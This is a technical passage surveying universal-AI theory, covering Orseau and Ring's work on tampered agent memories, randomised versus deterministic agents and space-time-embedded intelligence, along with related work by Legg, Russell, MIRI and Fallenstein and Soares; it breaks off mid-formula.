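Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can fool the prediction-seeking agent infinitely often even if the agent has a watch. They consider two simple worlds, one that always shows 0 and one that always shows 1. Solomonoff's method makes only a finite number of mistakes in a deterministic world, so after some step $T$ the agent's behaviour in both worlds is computable. A third environment can therefore compute the agent's actions in both worlds, using a finite table for the first $T$ steps and a program for the rest.

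This third environment shows zeros for $T$ steps. It then replaces the memory with the record of a life in the world of ones, switches to a record of the world of zeros at the next step, and continues to alternate. At each step the agent remembers a past of the right length in which it saw only zeros or only ones, and in which every action is one it would have taken.

The reward-driven agent is vulnerable because in some environments it stops exploring and settles on a computable routine. Extra exploration might not help, because the agent must still collect reward for an ever larger share of the time and so follows a computable routine on most steps. If the environment can predict which steps those are, the agent is still vulnerable.

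Both arguments show that the deceptive environment exists, but not how to build it, because the value of $T$ and the table of early actions depend on an agent that no computer can run. A real program is easier to fool, since anyone with a copy of it and enough computing power can run it on invented observations and record what it does.

By contrast, Orseau and Ring claim that no environment can alter the knowledge-seeking agent's memory more than finitely many times while keeping the history both policy-consistent and watch-consistent. They argue that if the agent's actions were predictable, there could be two worlds that respond identically to the actions it takes and differently to an action it never takes. The agent would never find out which world it was in, which would contradict Orseau's earlier theorem that it eventually learns how its world responds. They conclude that its actions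 are unpredictable, so the environment can't fabricate them.

Orseau and Ring caution that the environment might be able to transform a genuine history into another consistent one without predicting anything, for example by swapping every 0 and 1. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they have not proved that every such transformation fails.

The protection has other limits. "Finitely many" alterations could be any number, and a single one can replace the agent's whole past. Without a watch, the deletion trick works on the knowledge-seeker as well as on any other deterministic agent. A computable approximation of the knowledge-seeker would be predictable, so it would lose the property the argument depends on.

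An agent might instead encrypt its records to protect them. Orseau and Ring say this works at best in environments that let the agent write to its own memory, and many don't. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard thought it more realistic to give the agent a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. The agent would store secret keys there and use them to compute an authentication code for the contents of its larger, vulnerable memory. Without the keys, the environment couldn't produce a valid code for a false history.

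The environment could still restore an old memory together with its old, valid code, so the secure part would also need a step counter, which is effectively a watch. Hibbard adds that an agent built this way would have a reason to defend its secure memory.

### Why a coin-flipper can beat every deterministic agent

Orseau and Ring's third theorem says that in some environments every deterministic reward-driven agent does worse than one that picks its actions at random. Take two actions, 0 and 1. The environment works as follows:

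1. At step 1 it ignores the action, pays nothing and sets the memory to a fixed state, $o^0$.
2. At step 2 it notes the agent's action, $a_2$, pays nothing and sets the memory to $o^0$ again.
3. At every later step it compares the new action with $a_2$. If they match, it pays nothing and sets the memory to $o^0$. If they differ, it pays 1 and sets the memory to another state, $o^1$.

A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state. It was in state $o^0$ when it chose $a_2$ and is in it again at step 3, so it chooses $a_2$ again. It earns nothing, returns to $o^0$ and repeats this forever. An agent that flips a fair coin picks an action different from $a_2$ half the time. Its expected total reward over 1,000 steps is $998 \times 0.5 = 499$, and its long-run average reward is 1/2 per step.

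For a general set of actions $A$, the paper gives the random agent's average as $1/|A|$, and Hibbard repeats this figure, but it doesn't match the environment in the proof. A uniformly random action differs from $a_2$ with probability $1 - 1/|A|$, so with four actions the average is 3/4 rather than 1/4. The two figures agree only when there are two actions. The paper's figure would be right if the environment rewarded just one alternative, such as the action listed after $a_2$.

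The theorem still holds despite the slip, because the proof requires only that the deterministic agent earn 0 and the random agent's long-run average stay above some positive constant. The value $1 - 1/|A|$ is at least 1/2 whenever the agent has at least two actions.

A biased policy can do better than a fair coin here. Suppose the agent picks action 1 with probability 0.9 in state $o^0$ and always picks action 0 in state $o^1$. With probability 0.9, $a_2$ is action 1. The agent then eventually picks 0 in state $o^0$, moves to $o^1$, and earns 1 at every step after that. If $a_2$ is action 0, it alternates between the two states and averages about 0.47. Its overall long-run average is about 0.95. The agent needs randomness only to leave $o^0$, and it can rely on its memory after that.

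A watch would also remove the need for randomness. An agent that knew the time could choose action 0 at step 2 and action 1 at every later step, earning a reward of 1 each time. So the deterministic agent without a watch loses because it cannot tell step 2 from step 3.

Decision theorists study the same difficulty under the name of imperfect recall. In their standard puzzle, an absent-minded driver passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. If he drives on with probability $p$ at each exit, he expects

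$$4p(1-p) + p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Like Orseau and Ring's agent, he gains by randomising because he has to use one rule in two situations that look the same. But his road doesn't react to him, while their environment bases its payments on what the agent did before.

Orseau and Ring compare the result to game theory, where a player may need to randomise to avoid being predictable. Hibbard's example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. In his simulations, two programs learned to predict each other, and the winner of each round gained computing resources. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources. The game became stable when the programs made random choices more often. Orseau and Ring's environment doesn't have to compete for computing resources, because it only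 has to remember one action.

The random choice has to come from somewhere the environment can't reach. Most computer programs produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a stored number. If that number is in the agent's memory, the environment resets it along with everything else, and the agent makes the same "random" choice each time.

Even agents with perfect memories can need randomness in order to explore. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that every deterministic policy, AIXI included, has some environment in which it doesn't settle to within 1/4 of the best achievable value. Kim and Lee's agent picks a random action at a small fixed rate, so that it keeps trying things it would otherwise neglect. In the memory paper's example there is little to explore, and the agent's trouble is that it can't change its mind.

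### An agent that knows its memory may be false

Orseau and Ring then consider an agent that allows for alterations. It has a stochastic policy $\tilde\pi(a \mid m)$, which gives the probability of each action in each memory state. In an environment $\nu$ with true history $h$, the value of the policy is

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \sum_{a} \tilde\pi(a \mid m) \sum_{o} \nu(o \mid ha)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(o) + V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}(hao)\big],$$

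where $m$ is the last thing the environment wrote and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The best policy is the one with the highest value at the start, averaged over all environments. The formula follows the true history, but the policy can see only $m$. The utility, too, scores what the environment writes, so an environment that writes a pleasant false memory gives the agent as much utility as one that earns it.

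Orseau and Ring call this definition "not very informative". It ranks whole policies before the agent's life begins, but doesn't show what kind of world an agent with memory $m$ is probably in. The agent doesn't even know how many steps have passed.

Working out the answer from inside the world leads to a regress. To evaluate an action, the agent has to predict what it will do at the next step. Its next self won't know what came before, so to predict that self's choice, the agent must consider every past that could have produced that self's memory. Each of those pasts includes choices by earlier selves that faced the same problem about their own futures. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past and only has to work out the future.

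Orseau and Ring stop the regress by ignoring how the agent chooses. They treat every sequence of actions of a given length as equally likely and ask how often each environment would produce the memory $m$:

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) := \sum_{q} w_q \sum_{t} \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma} \cdot \frac{\#\{a_{1:t} : q(a_{1:t})_t = m\}}{|A|^t}$$

The prior weight of environment $q$ is $w_q$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the $\gamma_t$. The fraction on the right is the share of action sequences of length $t$ after which $q$ writes exactly $m$. The agent doesn't know the time, so the formula sums over all possible times. It weights each time by $\gamma_t$ because probability can't be spread evenly over infinitely many steps.

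Suppose there are two actions and the agent finds a memory of ten ones. Let $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, so that $\Gamma = 10$ and the factor for step 10 is about 0.035. The paper describes three environments that could have written this memory:

- The print-ones environment writes $t$ ones at step $t$, whatever the agent does. All 1,024 action sequences lead to this memory at step 10, so the environment contributes 0.035 of its prior weight.
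- The copycat environment writes down the agent's own actions. Only one sequence in 1,024 leads to ten ones, so it contributes about 0.000034 of its weight.
- The static environment writes the same ten ones at every step. It contributes 0.9 of its weight, but its program has to specify the string, which makes the program longer and the weight smaller.

If the print-ones and copycat programs are equally long, the agent should consider print-ones 1,024 times as likely. If the static program is 6 bits longer than print-ones, print-ones is about 2.5 times as likely as the static environment. If the memory instead contains a hundred ones and the static program is 12 bits longer, the factor for step 100 is so small that the static environment becomes about 80 times as likely as print-ones.

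The agent's view of its world therefore depends heavily on weights whose main purpose is to keep a sum finite. Orseau and Ring suggest using $\gamma_t = 2^{-K(t)}$ instead, which falls about as slowly as it can while the sum stays finite. With these weights, print-ones and the static environment are about equally likely for any number of ones. Orseau and Ring also consider counting only the first time each environment writes a given memory, which would make the weights unnecessary, but they doubt that this would give the right probability. They suspect there may be no perfect way to assign probabilities to memories.

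By treating all action sequences as equally likely, the averaged formula also ignores that an agent with a deterministic policy would never have chosen most of them. The two-lever agent used this knowledge to detect a false memory. A stochastic agent can rule out fewer sequences this way, and one that chooses by coin flip can't rule out any. If a policy picks the left lever nine times in ten, a record of ten right pulls in a row has a probability of one in ten billion, which is strong evidence of tampering but not proof. Orseau and Ring leave open how a stochastic agent should check its history, so the agent that does best in their third theorem can't use the test from their first theorem.

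Later work in universal AI has mostly assumed that the agent's record stays intact. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter studied an AIXI variant that uses a single distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns to predict that each percept repeats its last action, even though its history records every step correctly.

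## How is intelligence defined when the environment computes the agent?

In the memory paper, the environment could rewrite everything the agent remembered, but a computer outside the environment still ran the agent's program. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring removed that computer too. They wanted an equation whose solution would be a program that people could install on a real machine. They merged two existing definitions of intelligence, then moved the agent into the environment in two stages.

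### Legg's score for behaviour

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions of intelligence that psychologists had proposed, and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they add up the reward an agent can expect in every computable environment and give simpler environments more weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

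$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ over its whole life. The set $E$ contains only environments whose lifetime reward never exceeds 1. This removes the need for a horizon function, because each environment's reward schedule already favours early or late reward.

In a simple example, there are two worlds with two levers each. The first world takes 3 bits to describe, and only its left lever gives a reward. The second takes 5 bits, and only its right lever gives a reward. In both, pulling the rewarding lever in step $k$ earns $2^{-k}$, so an agent that always pulls it earns 1 in total. An agent that always pulls left scores $\tfrac18 \times 1 + \tfrac1{32} \times 0 = 0.125$. An agent that pulls left once, and switches to the right lever if it gets nothing, earns 1 in the first world and 1/2 in the second, so it scores about 0.141.

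A specialist scores poorly on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a high expected reward in the world of chess, but that world is complex and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue's expected reward is low everywhere else. AIXI has the highest score because it maximises this weighted average.

A high intelligence score doesn't guarantee success in any particular world. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Anyone who answers yes gets the note, so a sensible player soon answers yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live, but the sensible player is still more intelligent.

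The measure covers only what the agent does. The policy could be an incomputable function or a person pressing buttons, and the sum does not include the time it takes to reach a decision.

### Russell's score for programs

Computing time is central to the second definition. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian pointed out that a chess program that searches to the end of the game would find the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long, so in a tournament it would lose on time. They proposed comparing programs on a given machine instead of comparing ideal choices, since "it is over programs that designers have control".

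Their machine $M$, which they call an architecture, runs a program for one time step, updates its internal state and emits an action. If the program hasn't decided yet, the action may be to do nothing. The bounded-optimal program is the one that does best on $M$ across a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$:

$$l_{\text{opt}} := \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

$\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run. Only finitely many programs can fit on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one of them has the best expected tournament result, although nobody knows which.

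Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for a simpler case, a machine that reads the addresses on letters and must route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish in time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The 5-second procedure is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so it is better despite being less accurate. If the letter could arrive at any moment within twenty seconds, the 7-second procedure would be better, worth 0.455 compared with 0.375 for the 5-second one.

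In Orseau and Ring's theory, the utility function is external to both the agent and the environment. It defines the designer's problem, and the winning program need not contain a representation of it. This is still true in their final equation.

### One limit on the program, and a choice of successor

Orseau and Ring combined Legg's measure, which has a universal set of environments but no limits on computation, with Russell's bounded optimality, which limits computation but leaves the choice of environments to the designer. They also took Russell's definition to cover programs that rewrite themselves, although it doesn't explicitly mention them.

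In the merged version, a program gets $\tilde t$ steps of computation per cycle and $\tilde l$ bits of space, which must hold both its code and its working memory. It receives the latest observation and outputs an action together with the program that will run next. If it runs out of time or space, the machine supplies a default output. The best agent is the first program with the highest value:

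$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde t, \tilde l}} V(\pi_1, \lambda)$$

$$V(\pi_t, h) := \sum_{\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle} \pi_t(\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid h a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h') + V(\pi_{t+1}, h')\big]$$

As before, $\lambda$ is the empty history and $h' = h a_t o_t$ is the history one cycle later. The first sum covers everything the current program might output, the second covers everything the environment might return, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to one.

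In the 2011 papers, the agent took a maximum over actions whenever it had to decide. The merged definition has only one maximum, over initial programs, and the designer takes it before the agent starts. From then on the agent does whatever its program outputs, whether the program plans, follows simple rules or looks up answers in a table.

The program also no longer receives its history. It gets one observation per cycle, so it must write anything it will need later into its successor. Suppose $\tilde l$ is 1,000 bits and the code takes up 800, leaving 200 bits of memory. If the agent finds a 700-bit program that behaves the same way, it gains another 100 bits of memory, so improving its code and improving its memory are parts of the same problem.

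No algorithm can solve this equation exactly, but the solution, unlike AIXI, is an ordinary program that runs within the limits.

### Handing the program to the environment

The next version is the space-embedded agent, whose code and memory lie in the environment. As in the second 2011 paper, the agent proposes its next program and the environment returns the one that will run. But the agent's memory is now part of that program, so the environment may return the proposal unchanged, add a camera image to it, install an engineer's update or erase it. At this stage, Orseau and Ring set aside the limits $\tilde t$ and $\tilde l$ and let an outside oracle run the program instantly.

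This makes the separate channels for actions and observations unnecessary. If the environment can write anything into the agent's space, it can write the observation there, and if it can read whatever the agent writes, it can find the action there. The history is then a record of programs:

$$V(\pi_t, h) := \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\pi_t\pi'_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h\pi_t\pi'_t\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h\pi_t\pi'_t)\big]$$

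In this formula, $\pi'_t$ is what the program writes, $\pi_{t+1}$ is the program the environment returns, and $h$ is the sequence of all such pairs so far. A parcel sorter that wants to drop a parcel in bin 4 writes "bin 4" where the environment will read it. It learns what happened because the environment writes the result into its next program.

### Why no reward-seeker is best everywhere

Orseau and Ring conclude from this that for every agent $\pi$ there is an environment that, at every step, gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-driven agent does as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment.

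The proof needs only an environment that compares the agent's text with a stored copy of $\pi$ and ignores what the agent does. If the environment checks only for an exact match, a program that differs from $\pi$ by one unused line receives a reward of 1 per step, while $\pi$ receives 0 for identical behaviour.

The conclusion is less surprising than the construction, because even for agents outside the world, no policy is best in every environment. For example, one questioner might shoot anyone who answers yes in round thirteen, and another might shoot anyone who answers no. Every player still in the game at that round risks being shot by at least one of them, when a player who gave the other answer would have been safe. But those players can at least survive by changing their answer. If the environment punishes an agent for its text, no answer will help, and the agent can avoid the punishment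 only by becoming a different agent.

The result barely weakens the definition, because an environment that punishes a program has to contain a description of that program. If the program's shortest description is 1,000 bits long, the environment's is about as long, so the environment's weight under Solomonoff's prior is about $2^{-1000}$. For a 20-bit program, the weight is at most about one in a million. The definition requires only that some program has the best average, and this is still true.

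### Letting the environment do the computing

The space-embedded agent still depends on an oracle, which appears in the formula as the factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, the probability that running $\pi_t$ produces $\pi'_t$. In the last stage, Orseau and Ring replace this factor with another probability, $\rho'(\pi'_t \mid h\pi_t)$, which describes how the environment itself runs the program. The environment now supplies both factors, and their product is the probability that it moves from the old program to the new one by way of $\pi'_t$. Merging the two half-steps into one gives the space-time-embedded agent:

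$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The sequence $\pi_{<t}$ contains the agent's states up to the previous step, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes its current state. Only the environment's distribution $\rho$ determines what comes next. The agent affects the future only because $\rho$ depends on the agent's current state.

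The definition drops the time limit $\tilde t$ because the environment determines how much the agent can compute. The designer of a mail sorter doesn't need a rule that the program must finish in ten seconds. If the program takes too long, letters pile up and the machine jams, and the utility function takes the jam into account. The agent can also change how fast it computes, for example by moving to a better computer. According to Orseau and Ring, neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can predict or control such effects.

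The only remaining limit is that the first program can have at most $\tilde l$ bits. Without this limit there might be no best program. Suppose there are infinitely many possible worlds, each with its own password that keeps the agent alive, and the $n$th world has probability $2^{-n}$. A program that lists the first $n$ passwords survives with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. A longer list is always slightly better, so no finite program is best. With the limit, there are finitely many candidates, so at least one has the highest value. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step the agent can grow as large as the environment allows.

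| Definition | What the designer chooses | Who runs the program | Who writes the next program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's measure | Any policy | Nobody: the policy is a function | There is none |
| Bounded optimality | A program for a given machine | The machine, one time step at a time | Left implicit |
| Merged definition | A first program within $\tilde t$ steps and $\tilde l$ bits | A machine outside the environment | The agent |
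| Space-embedded | A first program | An oracle outside the environment | The environment, after reading the agent's proposal |
| Space-time-embedded | A first program of at most $\tilde l$ bits | The environment | The environment |

Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of the environment as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with several memory tapes. One tape holds the agent, and the machine reads and writes it like any other tape, with no special interface. Several agents could each have their own tape.

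### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring's other example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same simple rule. In the best-known one, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is live or dead. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The agent is a square block of cells whose starting pattern the designer chooses. With $\tilde l = 10{,}000$, the block is 100 cells wide and has about $10^{3010}$ possible patterns. Cells outside the block can start in any state.

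The utility could be 1 as long as a certain pattern within the block survives, and 0 once it is gone. Orseau and Ring call this pattern the agent's heart. A heart could be as simple as a two-by-two square of live cells, which never changes if left alone because each cell has three live neighbours. A collision with a glider from outside can destroy the heart. Gliders are small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid at one cell every four steps, so one that starts 400 cells away along the diagonal arrives after about 1,600 steps.

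The best first program is the starting pattern that keeps the heart going longest on average over all possible surroundings, with later steps weighted by the horizon function. It might surround the heart with defences, or detect gliders and move the heart out of the way. Orseau and Ring say that an agent with enough room may need to learn about its surroundings and react intelligently.

Suppose only two programs fit into the block. Program A survives each step with probability 0.9. Program B spends the first step on a risky rearrangement of its cells, which the heart survives with probability 0.8, but afterwards nothing can harm it. Let the weight of step $t$ be $(1-g)\,g^{t-1}$, where a larger $g$ gives more weight to later steps. Then

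$$V(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-g)\,g^{t-1}\, 0.9^{t} = \frac{0.9\,(1-g)}{1 - 0.9g}, \qquad V(B) = 0.8.$$

At $g = 0.5$, program A scores 0.82 and program B 0.80, so A is the better agent. At $g = 0.9$, A scores 0.47, while B still scores 0.80. Their scores are equal at $g = 5/9$. If every step counted equally over an unlimited future, each program's score would be the number of steps it could expect to survive, which is nine for A and infinite for B.

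Neither program changes between the two comparisons, so which one is more intelligent depends on the designer's horizon function. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this dependence in the original measure by rejecting a fixed discount rate, which would have produced a different definition of intelligence for each rate.

The comparison also doesn't depend on how B survives. B might be a pattern that predicts where the gliders will come from, or it might be an inert wall. If walls last longest, a wall is the most intelligent agent under this definition. Orseau and Ring could reply that a rich enough world, with a demanding enough utility function, will reward real intelligence. That seems plausible, but the definition would then depend on facts about the world that it doesn't specify.

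### Who knows the world, and who takes the maximum?

The term $\rho$ in the equation describes the world, and nobody knows what it should be. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it, but they recommend a universal distribution like Solomonoff's, biased by everything people know about the real world. They do know that the real universe lets intelligent patterns last for a long time, which they attribute partly to our protective skulls.

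Orseau and Ring also leave unclear how the first program enters $\rho$. The formula conditions on $\pi_1$ in the same way as on later states, but $\pi_1$ could be read either as evidence about the world or as a program that a designer inserts from outside. Suppose a friendly world and a hostile world are equally likely. Engineers in the friendly world write program A nine times in ten and program B otherwise, while those in the hostile world do the reverse. The heart always survives in the friendly world and never in the hostile one, whichever program runs. If $\pi_1$ counts as evidence, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1, although neither helps the heart survive. If a designer inserts $\pi_1$ from outside, both score 0.5. The second reading fits the aim of choosing a good program, but the first fits a theory in which the programmers are part of the environment too.

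MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* objects that Orseau and Ring's definition measures an agent from the standpoint of a kind of super-intelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. An embedded agent cannot step outside the universe to think about how to think. MIRI wanted a theory of rational belief for such an agent, with foundations as strong as those Bayesian probability gives to an agent outside its world.

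Orseau and Ring would defend the equation as a description of the situation of programmers, who choose a first program and then release it. They say it "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build an AGI. They also write that only the processes that define the first program exercise genuine choice, and that those processes are part of the environment. In saying so, they concede much of MIRI's point. A human programmer has limited time and memory, and must search through $2^{1000}$ candidates if the program can be 1,000 bits long. Choosing a good way to search is again a problem for an embedded agent, and the equation doesn't help solve it. The definition is sound as a target for designers, but it doesn't explain how a human or machine inside the world should reason.

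Wyeth and Hutter, who work on universal AI, reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 paper on embeddedness failures. They wrote that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but makes so few assumptions that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The form of the equation supports their doubt. An engineer who chooses a bridge design to maximise the expected number of years it stands is solving the same problem, with the bridge as $\pi_1$ and the weather in $\rho$. AIXI's equation makes stronger assumptions, which let Hutter prove results such as how quickly its predictions improve. The 2012 paper has one result about what agents can achieve. It uses an environment that punishes a particular program, and it already holds for space-embedded agents. Orseau and Ring acknowledge part of this drawback. They say that for narrow AI their framework could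 count as a step backward from Russell's, because it hides the loop of actions and observations and so makes the agent's behaviour harder to reason about.

### Where does the agent end?

The designer sets a boundary around the first program, but nothing maintains it once the automaton starts running and cells inside and outside the block affect each other. The heart may drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring say the symbol $\pi_t$ is then best understood as a window, the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates. The window can be the whole environment. If the utility is the share of live cells in a large finite grid, the best first program may be a pattern that spreads and leaves nothing recognisable as the original agent.

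Orseau and Ring raise new questions about the agent's identity without answering them. They ask whether the agent is defined by its first program, its utility function or its horizon function, where the boundary between agent and environment lies, and what it means for such an agent to live and die. In the heart example, the utility function answers the last question by defining the agent as dead once the heart is gone. If the pattern builds a second heart elsewhere before the first one is hit, whether it has survived depends on whether the utility function counts the copy. Similarly, whether Orseau's later agents chose to teleport or stay depended on which slots they cared about.

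In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe the boundary between agent and environment more exactly. Their agent is an automaton, a machine with an internal state, inputs and outputs. It sits inside an environment, such as the Game of Life again, that can simulate any algorithm and in which each cell depends only on its neighbours. They prove that if the agent's inputs are exactly the outside cells that determine its internal state some fixed number of steps later, then the usual picture of an agent and a separate environment holds, with the automaton behaving like a policy with a memory and everything outside it behaving like an environment that the agent only partly observes.

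For the 100-cell-wide block, the cells that matter over one step form a ring one cell wide, which contains 404 cells. Over 50 steps the ring is 50 cells wide and contains 30,000 cells, three times as many as the block. So if the division is to be exact, an agent that takes 50 steps to process an input must count a ring of its surroundings 50 cells wide as input.

The condition doesn't identify agents, because every finite patch of the grid has such a ring, including a patch of dead cells. It also applies to a fixed set of cells, so it doesn't follow a heart that drifts. Lewandowski and colleagues instead wanted to explain why an agent should keep learning. They point out that neither AIXI nor Orseau and Ring's embedded version deals with learning under limited capacity. Any agent inside such a world is smaller than the world. They define an objective, interactivity, that rewards complex behaviour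 the agent can still predict from its own experience. Under that objective, an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal. In their experiments, deep networks with nonlinear layers had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as they grew.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) later considered whether a given part of the world is an agent at all. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining an object by its mechanics and explaining it by its goals. People explain a falling stone the first way and a chess player the second, but both explanations can apply to the same object. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room at the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to explain by its goal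 of winning than by its list of weights.

They turned this into a calculation. An observer considers two mixtures of hypotheses. The device mixture $M_d$ contains rules that turn inputs into outputs, and the agent mixture $M_g$ contains goals that the system might be pursuing more or less well. If the observer starts with equal belief in both, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system with inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ is an agent:

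$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

"Agents and Devices" tests its definition on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation is that the triangle's next move depends on its last move and on what is in front of it. The agent explanation is that it is heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by more than 900 to 1. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple reactive rule would have been unlikely to get there at all. When it moved at random, neither explanation fit well, and the device explanation was favoured with a probability of 0.92.

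Whether a system is better explained as an agent or as a device depends on the observer's prior. A difficulty with Solomonoff's prior is that the device explanation is never worse by more than a fixed amount. Any agent can be written as a device that includes a program for pursuing goals, and the fixed amount is the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also gives less weight to explanations that take longer to compute.

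Their method could tell a heart that sits behind a wall from one that dodges gliders, a difference the 2012 definition does not capture. But the method assumes "a clearly identified system" that takes inputs and gives outputs. In the Game of Life, someone would first have to choose the patch of cells, a choice the 2012 equation leaves open. Lewandowski and colleagues' condition could supply candidate patches, and an observer could test each one. There would be an enormous number of overlapping patches, and different observers might choose different ones.

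### Self-reference, avoided from outside

An agent that the environment computes can't think without changing the environment. When it calculates the consequences of an action, it also has to consider the consequences of the calculation. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that this makes the problem self-referential, but say that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely". The designer computes the value of every possible first program and picks the best. That program "may, or may not" deal with self-reference, and does so to whatever extent is useful in its environment.

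This is like finding the best chess program by holding a tournament. The organiser doesn't need to understand chess, and the winner will handle endgames as well as any entrant. But a programmer can't learn from the tournament how to write the winner, or how the winner should reason about its own moves. Taking the designer's point of view instead of the agent's therefore avoids but doesn't resolve the regress that stopped Orseau and Ring in the memory paper, where each self had to predict the next.

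An agent inside the world that wants to rewrite itself must judge its successor from within that world. Fallenstein and Soares accepted that the space-time model fits the real world better than the traditional framework, but they directed their warning about self-reference at this model, in which an agent's future versions are an ordinary part of the environment.

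## How can such an agent trust its own future versions?

Orseau and Ring's equation ranks programs from outside the world. Fallenstein and Soares asked what happens when a program already running inside the world tries to pursue the same goal. They argue that the equation describes what a self-improving AGI wants from its next version just as well as what programmers want from the first. A program inside the world can't assume, as AIXI's formula does, that its later self will go on maximising expected utility, so it needs a reason to believe that the new version will behave well. But it can use a single method to compare a complete redesign with no change at all, since both are ways of arranging part of its environment.

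The question is then how a program can justify replacing itself, rather than which program scores highest. Fallenstein and Soares answer this for one simple kind of agent, and much of their answer is negative.

### An agent that acts only on proof

They reduce the 2012 model to a single decision. The agent receives one observation $o$ and picks one action $a$, both from finite sets. The action includes the agent's own next state, so the agent can install a new program or keep the old one. A function $EU(o,a)$, with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of taking $a$ after observing $o$.

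The agent has only a definition of the function $EU$ in the language of set theory. It can try to prove comparisons from this definition without ever calculating $EU$. Similarly, someone can know that two lottery tickets are worth at least as much as one without knowing what a ticket is worth.

The agent's design has three parts:

- The fallback policy, $\pi_{fb}$, supplies a default action for every observation.
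- The suggester looks for something better. It returns an action $a$ with a formal proof that $EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$.
- The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default action.

The suggester can be a huge search program that nobody understands, because checking a proof is mechanical, however hard the proof was to find. Suppose a parcel sorter's default is to keep running its current program, which puts 60% of parcels in the right bin. If the suggester proposes a new routine with a valid proof that it does at least as well, the sorter adopts it. If the proof has a gap, the sorter rejects the routine, even if it would in fact do better.

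An agent of this kind never does worse than its fallback if the theorems of its proof system are true. Fallenstein and Soares connect this to the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel's wish for a machine that was "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". Any benefit would come from the suggester, and a fallback of doing nothing limits the harm.

The model is less embedded than the one it came from, because it reduces everything the world might do to the agent, apart from sending it an observation, to one probability that the boundary between the two breaks down. It also relies on proof, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that a proof about the environment must start from an assumed prior, and so is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend it as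 a natural tool for reasoning about source code, where an agent may want very high confidence before it makes a change.

### Löb's theorem and the successor that nobody can approve

Now suppose that action $a$ installs a successor of the same design, with policy $\pi'$. The value of the action is

$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o', \pi'(o')),$$

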